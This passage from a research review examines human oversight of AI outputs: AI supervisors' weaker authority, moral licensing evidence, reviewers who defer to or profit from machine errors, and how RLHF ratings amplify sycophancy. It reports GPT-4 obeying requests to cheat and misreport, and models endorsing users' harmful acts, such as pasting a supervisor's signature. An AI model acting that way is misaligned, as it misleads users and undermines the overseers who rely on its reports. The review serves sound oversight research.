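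This could be good news for oversight if people resisted only the bad instructions. However, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor's good advice less. In their six experiments, 1,642 people in total imagined working for a company whose human or AI supervisor recommended volunteering, donating or walking for charity. In the first two, participants stated a plan, read the recommendation and could then revise the plan. The researchers scored the change as

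Compliance = (final plan − first plan) / (recommendation − first plan)

Someone who planned 100 hours of volunteering, read a recommendation of 416 and settled on 258 would have a compliance score of 0.5. For volunteering, compliance averaged 0.67 with a human supervisor and 0.34 with an AI. This difference was barely significant, and was no longer significant at the usual threshold after adjustment for age, gender and familiarity with AI. For charity walking, compliance averaged 0.64 with a human and 0.45 with an AI. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to people worrying less about what an AI supervisor will think of them, and compliance rose when the AI seemed more human. Participants only imagined the hours, steps and donations, so the study measured their intentions.

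Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that AI supervisors have less authority than human ones in both directions. That fits the finding that AI and human advisers were equally effective in the die-roll task. Advisers in that task supplied only a text with reasons, and participants rolled in private, so they didn't have to worry about anyone's opinion of them. A human adviser therefore lacked much of the advantage that a human supervisor has.

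What the receiver wants probably matters too. Reporting a 6 earned the participant money, so a little permission was enough. An employee told to discriminate against a colleague normally gains nothing by obeying. If she doesn't want to do it, a good reason won't do much to persuade her, and the supervisor has to rely on authority, which an AI lacks. This reconciliation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by varying whether the AI advises or supervises and whether the employee profits from breaking the rule. It would also need a group that receives no instructions as a baseline, because the AI's effect could be weaker than a human supervisor's and still be large.

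The claims system can only advise the reviewer, but she wants the hour it offers her, so its lack of authority should protect her very little. If it suggested backdating a form, which gains her nothing, she should find that easier to reject than the same request from her manager in person. A recommendation she knows her manager has approved could be harder to resist, since it would have a person's authority behind it.

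## Moral licensing: whether good conduct loosens later judgement

People can also draw permission from their own past conduct. If the claims reviewer has spent the morning overturning three improper refusals, she may feel freer to accept a recommendation to skip a medical file than she would have been first thing that day. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after behaving well.

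The evidence comes mostly from students and online participants who did, remembered or imagined something good and then faced another choice. None of them reviewed AI outputs, and other researchers who repeated the experiments failed to find many of the published effects.

### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the theory. One treats good deeds as credits. A good deed raises a person's opinion of herself above the level at which she feels comfortably moral, so she can then do something bad without falling below that level. The reviewer still thinks it is wrong to skip the file, but after her good conduct this morning she feels she can skip it and still see herself as moral.

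The other version treats good deeds as credentials, or proof of character. The reviewer now knows that she is careful, and she presumes that a careful person who skips a file has a sensible reason, so skipping one no longer seems wrong to her.

Credentials should therefore work only when the later act is of the same kind as the earlier good one and is open to interpretation, since proof that someone isn't sexist can't make theft look innocent. Credits can also excuse unrelated acts, so a weekend of volunteering could make the reviewer laxer on Monday. Credits should not excuse a blatant wrong of the same kind as the good act, because she would feel like a hypocrite.

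### Rejecting sexist statements

In the experiment that started this research, the good conduct consisted of rejecting bad material, so it resembles oversight more than most later experiments do. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked Princeton students whether five negative statements about women were right or wrong. Sixty students judged statements about "most" women, such as "most women are not really smart". Another 59 judged statements about "some" women, which were harder to reject, and a baseline group of 81 saw no statements. On average, students rejected 4.15 of the five "most" statements but only 2.49 of the five "some" statements.

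Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with building contractors. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for men. Ratings averaged 4.8 in the "most" group, 4.3 in the "some" group and 4.5 at baseline. The difference came from the men, who averaged 5.1, 4.4 and 4.6 in the same order, while women's ratings hardly varied.

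The men apparently had to reject the blatantly sexist statements to feel licensed. Monin and Miller tested whether reading the statements had put sexist ideas into the men's heads by having 39 other men rate how ambiguous each statement was, without judging whether it was right. Reading the statements in this way had no effect on the job ratings.

In a second experiment, 132 students first chose among five job applicants. The best-qualified applicant was a woman or a Black man for some students and a White man for the rest. Students whose best-qualified applicant was a woman or a Black man later leaned more towards a man or a White person for a different job (4.8 against 4.4). Picking the best-qualified applicant is weak evidence that someone is unprejudiced, but it seemed to be enough to produce the effect. A third experiment found a similar effect when the person collecting the second answer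 didn't know about the first, which suggests that students were reassuring themselves and not just the experimenter. But that experiment had only 30 participants in three groups.

### Correcting the average effect

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. They estimated an effect of d = 0.31, meaning that people who had just done something good later behaved worse than the control group by 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who has just done something good behaves worse than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

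They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. The average study had about 81 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. If journals mostly print studies that find an effect, the published average will be too high.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to remove this bias from a later and larger data set. They first corrected errors in it, including one effect of about 0.5 that appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. The remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27. They then used a method that fits a line to the results of small and large studies:

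Expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of about 0.25. For a study so large that its standard error is almost zero, the line predicts −0.05, or no licensing. Another method, which estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect even this is too high, because the estimate fell to about 0.05 or less when they assumed journals also favour results just short of significance.

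Ferguson and colleagues analysed 217 effects and found licensing only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating. Those effects averaged 0.25 before correction and about zero afterwards. They also found no licensing in the conditions where the credits and credentials theories predict it.

The main exception is people who know they are being watched. Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. The effect was 0.65 when participants knew that others would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody observed them. After correction, these figures fell to 0.51 and about zero. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing depends on reputation, because a small lapse does little harm to someone with a good name. The result for observed people comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, and the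 interval around 0.51 runs from 0 to 0.79.

| Meta-analysis | Effects included | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | All | 0.31 | Not reported |
| Kuper and Bott | All | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Second act was bad | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00, depending on the method |
| Rotella and colleagues | Nobody observed participants | 0.13 | About 0 |
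| Rotella and colleagues | Others saw participants' responses | 0.65 | 0.51 |

### Repeating the experiments

Large replications avoid the problem of unpublished results. The one most favourable to moral licensing repeated the cement-company experiment at many laboratories with 3,134 people. Kuper and Bott report that it found an effect of 0.15, whereas Ferguson and colleagues calculated an effect of 0.87 for the original. The replication did not find the original's difference between men and women, although *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a reply from the original study's side, points out that the theory had never predicted one.

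*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the job-applicant experiment with 932 people. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08). It was reversed for gender (−0.38 to −0.50), so people who had been able to hire a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

Giurge, Lin and Effron, in *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary*, let Democratic voters endorse a woman for president before reading about the cement company. They found no licensing in either of their two experiments, which had 4,371 participants in total. Effron had earlier co-written research that reported that endorsing Barack Obama licensed people to favour White people, so the team had no obvious reason to want a null result.

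All these replications tested prejudice. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, checked more broadly by drawing studies at random from the whole literature and repeating them online with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, two did (8%), one of them only marginally, and 18 showed no effect. In the one clear success, people declared less of their taxable income after earning it on a platform with a social purpose. That is closer to an overseer's temptations than most of the other studies, but one success in 25 attempts could easily be luck.

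Licensing is therefore probably very small or absent unless someone is watching. Given Rotella and colleagues' result, the effect could still be larger in public, and online replications would have missed this.

### When good conduct leads to more good conduct

The remaining five replications by Donnelly and colleagues found that people behaved better after a good deed, which researchers call moral consistency. If there were no effect, chance would produce fewer than one such result in 25 replications, so these results support consistency more than licensing.

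Most other evidence for consistency comes from foot-in-the-door experiments, in which researchers make a small request and then a larger one. Foss and Dempsey (1979) found that people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.44 towards further good conduct across 37 such results, and correcting for missing studies did not shrink it. But most of these experiments were small, and agreeing to two requests for help is quite different from judging two documents.

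The usual explanation for moral consistency is that people infer what kind of person they are from their actions, then act accordingly. The credentials theory starts from the same inference but predicts the opposite behaviour, so researchers need to explain when each occurs. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a literature review, concludes that people tend to act consistently when they connect a good deed with their values, and tend to feel licensed to behave worse when they think concretely about what they have done. Other researchers have proposed that a good deed leads to licensing if it required little sacrifice and to consistency if it required more.

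Ferguson and colleagues tested versions of both ideas across the literature. Whether an experiment directed attention to the deed or to the person's values made no detectable difference. It also didn't matter whether people had performed the good deed or only imagined it, a rough measure of how much the deed demanded of them, once the analysis allowed for other differences between the studies. Nobody can yet reliably predict which effect will occur.

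### The prediction for reviewers

If moral licensing applies to oversight, a reviewer who has just rejected several bad outputs would approve the next doubtful one more readily. A system that makes many obvious mistakes would then create an extra risk, because each easy rejection would make her a little more confident in her own vigilance. If people instead try to stay consistent with their earlier conduct, the same rejections would make her stricter.

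A reviewer might also feel licensed because she sees the job itself as virtuous. If the review is right, telling her that she has stopped 12 wrongful refusals this week should encourage licensing, because it draws attention to what she has done, while reminding her that her job exists to protect sick people should encourage consistency. Ferguson and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on either prediction.

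No published experiment appears to have tested moral licensing in people who review AI outputs, so the size of any effect is a guess. If reviewers wrongly approve 20% of doubtful outputs and their leniency follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would raise that rate to about 24%, and an effect of 0.51 would raise it to about 37%. Researchers would need roughly 1,350 reviewers in each of two groups, each judging one doubtful case, to detect the smaller increase reliably. The larger figure may be more relevant to overseers because their names are on their decisions, but answering an experimenter in person is different from leaving an entry in a log that perhaps nobody will read.

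A reviewer may approve more outputs after a run of rejections for reasons other than moral licensing. Fatigue may make her approve more regardless of her earlier decisions, and a break should reduce that effect. She may also think a fourth bad output is unlikely after three in a row, as a gambler expects red after a run of black. This belief depends on the cases she has seen, so it should arise even if a colleague rejected them, whereas licensing requires that she rejected them herself. The same belief should make her more suspicious after a long run of good outputs.

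The reviewer also has a good reason to become stricter, because three bad outputs in a row suggest that the system is unreliable. This added strictness could hide a real licensing effect. Researchers could hold most of these influences constant by comparing reviewers who reject three bad outputs with reviewers who study the same outputs for as long but see a colleague reject them.

### Why licensing does not favour harmful suggestions

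Even a strong licensing effect would not by itself explain why harmful suggestions influence people more than beneficial ones. Licensing depends on what a person did earlier, and Leib and colleagues' participants had no good deed to draw on when they read advice about the die roll. Monin and Miller stress that credentials only make people more comfortable acting on a motive they already have. Licensing should therefore make rule-breaking more likely with or without a suggestion.

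Suppose that earlier good conduct raises average rule-breaking by the same amount L at baseline (B), after a harmful suggestion (H) and after a prosocial one (G). The asymmetry is then

(H + L) + (G + L) − 2(B + L) = H + G − 2B

and L cancels out. The result is slightly different if a licence works by reducing the moral cost of cheating, as excuses did in the earlier model. A licence that cut this cost by a fifth would raise the share who cheat from 25% to 31% without advice, from 36% to 45% after dishonest advice and from 19% to 24% after honest advice. The gap between the effects of dishonest and honest advice would grow from 4.9 to 6.2 percentage points, but only because the model already contained an asymmetry for the licence to enlarge.

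Licensing could create an asymmetry if good advice acted as a licence. Someone might read a text in favour of honesty, feel honest for agreeing with it, and then lie as much as before. The low guilt that Leib and colleagues measured after honest advice would fit this account. But the men who only read Monin and Miller's sexist statements gained no licence, and readers of honest advice also had no chance to act on their agreement before they reported a number. An experiment could ask some readers to endorse the honest advice before they roll the die. If endorsing it gives them a licence, they should report higher numbers than people who only read it. If it makes them want to act consistently with the advice, they should report lower ones.

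## Reviewers who could correct a machine but gain from its error

In the advice experiments, participants made the decision and an adviser tried to influence it. Many overseers instead review decisions a machine has already made. The claims system, for example, refuses a claim, and the refusal goes out unless the reviewer stops it. Her power to overrule the system protects claimants only if she uses it even when letting the error stand would save her an hour.

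Some of the evidence on such reviewers comes from records of real decisions by child-welfare staff in an American county, and from an experiment with professionals from banks and human resources departments. Most of the other reviewers were students, freelancers and online participants.

### Keeping the benefit of a bad decision

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments on two ways of combining a person with a machine. When the person decided and the machine served as a corrective, people made similar decisions to those made with a human corrective. When the machine decided and the person could correct it, people took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them.

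This is a more direct warning about oversight than the die-roll results. Someone who follows dishonest advice still has to report the false number herself, while a reviewer can benefit from a machine's bad decision just by leaving it in place. That may make it easier to exploit an error than to act on dishonest advice, but a fair comparison would need the same money at stake in both cases.

The result could occur even if machines do not make people behave worse. Suppose 40% of people would take an unfair payment if they decided alone, and 40% leave an unfair payment in place when a machine has chosen it. They behave no worse with the machine, but human review still fails to stop 40% of the unfair payments it was meant to catch. An insurer that relies on human review therefore needs reviewers who are more willing to correct an error that benefits them than they would be to refuse an unfair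 payment if they decided alone.

### Three ways to let an error through

A reviewer can approve a wrong refusal for three reasons, and the log entry is the same for each. She may not notice the error. She may notice something odd but defer, because she trusts the system or her employer more than her own judgement. Or she may know that the refusal is wrong and approve it because she profits from it.

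Let n be the share of errors she notices, d the share of noticed errors on which she defers, and p the share of the remaining ones that she knowingly keeps for her own benefit. The share of errors that she approves is then

False approvals = (1 − n) + n × d + n × (1 − d) × p

If she notices 70% of errors, defers on 20% of those and keeps a quarter of the rest, she approves 30 + 14 + 14 = 58 of every 100 errors. Training that raised n, the share she notices, to 90% would reduce this only to 10 + 18 + 18 = 46, because she would still defer on or keep some of the errors she newly noticed.

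Now suppose the errors make more work for her, for instance because the system wrongly marks simple claims for a long review. She has no reason to keep these errors, so p is zero and she approves 44 of 100. The difference between 58 and 44 is a form of the asymmetry, and in this example it comes entirely from profiting. Deferring and not noticing would let through both kinds of error equally, unless her self-interest also affects how hard she looks. Chan's loan officers opened fewer explanations when they earned a bonus from repaid loans, which suggests that it sometimes does.

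### Errors that nobody could see

Greed cannot explain why reviewers approve errors that lose them money. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while 184 people could adjust it first.

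Sele and Chugunova paid for one randomly chosen prediction. It earned 15 Swiss francs if it was within five percentiles of the truth, less if it was further away, and nothing if it was more than 25 percentiles away. They counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles off, so anyone who left a large error uncorrected earned no bonus for that pupil.

Participants still adjusted large errors slightly less often than small ones (60% against 64%). When they adjusted, they changed predictions with large errors by an average of 9.6 percentiles and those with small errors by 11.3. Their changes made the predictions a little worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing. Yet the people who could adjust felt more confident in what they submitted.

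These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not lazy, but they had only the facts the model had used. A prediction is far off when a pupil did much better or worse than those facts suggest, and nothing in the facts reveals when that has happened. The reviewers therefore missed errors that were nearly impossible to notice. We can learn little from the experiment about a claims reviewer who can consult the medical file.

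Participants were also equally likely to adjust a recommendation whether it came from a person or the model, although when they did, they changed the person's by about 0.9 percentiles more. Automation bias can explain that small difference, but not the failure to correct large errors, which was the same for both sources.

### Child-welfare workers with the case in front of them

Reviewers did much better where they had other evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to send for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation,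 and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

A technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores, so they could compare workers' decisions with both the displayed and correct scores.

Workers overrode 34% of the tool's mandatory-investigation labels overall and 43% of the mistaken ones. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with an understated score, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

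The workers had no obvious gain from the errors, apart from avoiding the trouble of asking a supervisor. They could also hear what the caller said and look up the original records, where the missing information was still correct. Many had made such decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a case without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that all this helped, but a study of past records cannot establish which part mattered.

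The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. If they gave the displayed score only some weight and otherwise relied on the call and the records, their decisions would still follow the correct score more closely than the displayed one. This protection is useful, but it depends on workers examining the case themselves, and the claims system's recommendation encourages the reviewer to stop doing so.

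Workers also caught understated risk better than overstated risk. Except at the highest scores, they investigated cases with an inflated score about as often as cases with a correct one. Child-welfare workers have most reason to fear missing a case of abuse, so they may look for that error first and be weaker safeguards against inflated scores.

### Deferring to an assistant that is usually right

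Research on scalable oversight seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what happens when judges know that a system is usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a language model (GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four.

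Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. If they had always accepted the model's answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. A person who began at 50% and moved by the average amount would end up 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong.

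Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, for a total of 192 errors. Participants still gave the right answer in 72 cases, but in 20 of those the model had changed its answer during the conversation, and others were accidents, such as people clicking the wrong option. Participants found contradictions in the model's claims or pieced together the right answer from its replies in only 40 cases, about a fifth of all the errors. They also failed to accept roughly 100 of the model's correct answers, so their accuracy was lower than the model's.

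More time and outside sources did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 GPT-4 answers, of which 75% were again correct, and could spend about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, so the AI added almost nothing to accuracy, though a group of ten allows only a rough comparison.

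The web research made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and a judge who verifies those may become more convinced of the conclusion.

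*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which wrong support from a supposed AI system also affected people's judgements of defendants. Participants in these experiments did not need a selfish motive to accept an error.

Deference is often sensible, which makes it hard to train away. Let r be the share of a system's answers that are right, and suppose that a reviewer finds something odd k times as often in wrong answers as in right ones. Once she has found it, the odds that the answer is wrong are

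k × (1 − r) / r

For a system that is right 75% of the time, these odds exceed 1 to 1 when k is greater than 3. For one that is right 98% of the time, k must be greater than 49. The models that Recchia and colleagues used are old, and a reviewer of a better model would need much stronger grounds to assume that she was right and the model was wrong.

But a claims reviewer can also open the medical file before she accepts or overrules a refusal. A wrong refusal does far more damage than a wasted hour, so she should check the file even when the refusal is much more likely to be right than wrong. If she notices something odd and still doesn't look, she may say she trusts the system, but when checking would take her an hour, she may be acting out of self-interest.

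### Advice that fits a prejudice

A wrong recommendation can give reviewers benefits besides time or money, such as support for what they already believe. When people follow advice more readily because it matches a stereotype or an earlier opinion, researchers call this selective adherence.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this with predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence participants could see. In the first experiment, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, which is evidence against automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction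 came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place in the Netherlands soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped to single out families for childcare-benefit investigations, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments therefore show that prejudice can affect which advice people accept, but not that civil servants generally behave this way.

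De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of judges in Maryland who were given wrong sentencing recommendations in real cases because people had made mistakes in preparing them. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. They could evidently resist a wrong recommendation, but their preference for leniency, which nobody would call corrupt, let the mistakenly low ones through more easily.

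### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether a warning would help. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much that person had repaid.

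One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and displayed how much weight it gave each characteristic.

The professionals followed the two systems equally, but neither very much. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this was enough to change the outcome. The professionals favoured women when they decided alone and men when they used the generic system, which also biased their choices against Italian applicants. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

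Profit does not explain this well. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following their system, whichever one they had, but they mostly didn't. They also complained afterwards about having no feedback, so they could hardly have known how much the recommendations were worth to them.

Selective adherence does not explain it well either, although Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. In their data, a person's stated preferences influenced her choices about as strongly without AI as with either system. People seem to have kept their old preferences and added some of the system's.

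Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they also deferred to their employers, putting the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They saw representing the company as their role and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A claims reviewer with this attitude may recognise that a refusal is wrongful and still approve it because it saves the insurer money, even if she gains nothing herself. The evidence is limited to a few self-reports, but such loyalty would be hard to detect from reviewers' pay alone.

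EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers given a general warning about a system, but it did not test reviewers who were told that a particular recommendation was wrong.

### Telling the failures apart

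The table sorts the studies by what the reviewers stood to gain and by the failure that best fits the results.

| Study | Reviewers | Gain from the machine's error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Online participants | Yes | Profiting |
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | None; errors reduced their pay | Not noticing |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | None, except less effort | Partly avoided; many wrong scores had little effect |
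| Recchia and colleagues | Online participants and freelancers | None; some earned more for right answers | Deferring, mixed with not noticing |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public and civil servants | Support for a stereotype | Selective deferring in one experiment, but not among civil servants |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Personnel and banking professionals | Possibly higher pay, but without feedback | Deferring, perhaps to the employer |

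Only Krügel and colleagues' experiments directly support the idea that reviewers knowingly exploit a machine's errors. The other studies give good reasons to expect reviewers to approve errors, but most of those reasons also apply to errors that leave the reviewer worse off. They therefore do little to show that harmful suggestions influence overseers more than beneficial ones.

A single experiment could separate the three failures. Reviewers would check outputs with known errors, some of which would earn them money, some cost them money and some do neither. They would then earn a bonus for picking out the outputs that were wrong. If a reviewer approved an error and couldn't pick it out later, she hadn't noticed it. If she could, she had either deferred to the machine or approved the error for profit. To see how much was for profit, researchers would compare how often reviewers approved such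 errors when they paid and when they didn't. The later question might prompt some people to look harder, so researchers would also need a group who answered it without reviewing the outputs first.

### Whether the machine should check the human

Krügel and colleagues conclude from their results that the human should make the decision and the machine should correct it. This would remove the temptation to benefit from a machine's error by doing nothing, since the reviewer would have to make the selfish choice herself.

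Their other finding was that people decided in much the same way whether a machine or a human could correct them. This suggests that a machine can replace a human checker without making people's decisions worse. It doesn't show that the machine's corrections would be good. That depends on the machine's standards, and people wanted human oversight in the first place because machines sometimes make bad decisions.

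As a checker, the Joint Research Centre's generic system would have objected when a manager chose a woman over an equally qualified man. In Allegheny County, letting a faulty score make the final decision would have stopped investigations that the call workers rightly began. Language models are not obviously safer as checkers. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4 obeyed requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. It was acting for the cheater rather than checking her, and newer models vary widely, but willingness to misreport on request makes a model less suitable as a checker.

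Some checks require only facts, not moral standards. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) considers machines in this narrower role of detecting untrue statements. A claims system could likewise compare the reviewer's note that she had read the medical file with a record of whether she had opened it. But the record wouldn't show whether a reviewer who had opened the file then reached an honest conclusion.

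The other difficulty is choosing who makes the final decision. If the claims reviewer can dismiss the machine's objection, the objection is only advice, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect in the die-roll experiments. If she can't dismiss it, the machine makes the final decision, and someone else with nothing to gain from its errors has to catch them.

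## Raters who reward agreeable answers in training

When the claims reviewer approves a wrongful refusal, she harms one claimant, but if she also rates the system's recommendations, she can harm claimants whose files she never sees. Suppose she clicks "thumbs up" when the system suggests skipping a medical file and "thumbs down" when it recommends reading one. If the developer trains the next version on such ratings, that version will suggest skipping files more often to every reviewer.

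Most of the evidence on ratings of agreeable answers comes from people who asked a chatbot about their own lives and then judged its replies, in experiments or in ordinary use. None comes from people who review AI outputs as their job.

### How ratings train a model

In the classic method, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give every answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more common. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now add other signals, such as artificial examples based on written principles, but human feedback remains central, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

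A rater is an overseer because her task is to approve or reject what an AI system produces. Her verdict comes too late to stop the answer she is rating, but it affects later ones. Paid raters can also meet the stricter definition by Gaube and colleagues if a company assigns them the work and trains them for it. Ordinary users who click thumbs up or down don't meet that definition, but their ratings can also be used in training. When these users ask about a quarrel of their own, the answer they rate is a judgement of them.

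### How a slight preference grows

The loop starts with an answer that excuses something the user did. The user rates it well, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common. The result is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability P, the standard reward model sets the difference between their scores at

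r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the idealised case, training then changes the odds of the chatbot giving A rather than B:

New odds = old odds × e^(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's wedding, and 30% of the chatbot's answers excuse him while 70% are frank. If raters prefer the excuse 60% of the time, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an excuse by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The share of excuses rises to 39% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 5. If raters instead preferred the frank answer 60% of the time, training with β at 5 would cut the share of excuses to 5%.

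Raters can consistently reject the worst excuses and still teach the model to make milder ones. Suppose a fifth of the excuses are so blatant that raters choose them over a frank answer only 10% of the time, but they choose the mild ones 60% of the time. With β at 5, the blatant excuses practically disappear, while the mild ones grow from 24% of all answers to 72%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger batches, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. Training on ratings can therefore increase or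 reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters reward.

They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this. If they are right, users' ratings of their own conversations are a riskier source of training data than strangers' ratings.

### How often models take the user's side

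Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across three sets of prompts, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% above that of people, who endorsed 39% of the actions.
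- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, they endorsed 47%. One user proposed pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

The 49% seems to be the average of these three figures, which makes it a gap in percentage points. The average also depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. They picked the Reddit posts because readers had condemned the writer, so the human rate for those posts is zero by design.

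The rates also leave out every answer that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts explicitly endorsed or criticised the act. If about 47% of those were endorsements, the model explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all its answers about harmful acts, which is still a lot but far less than half.

### One conversation about a quarrel

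Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, which sided with only some of them.

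The table gives the effect of the affirming version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
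| Quality of the answer | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
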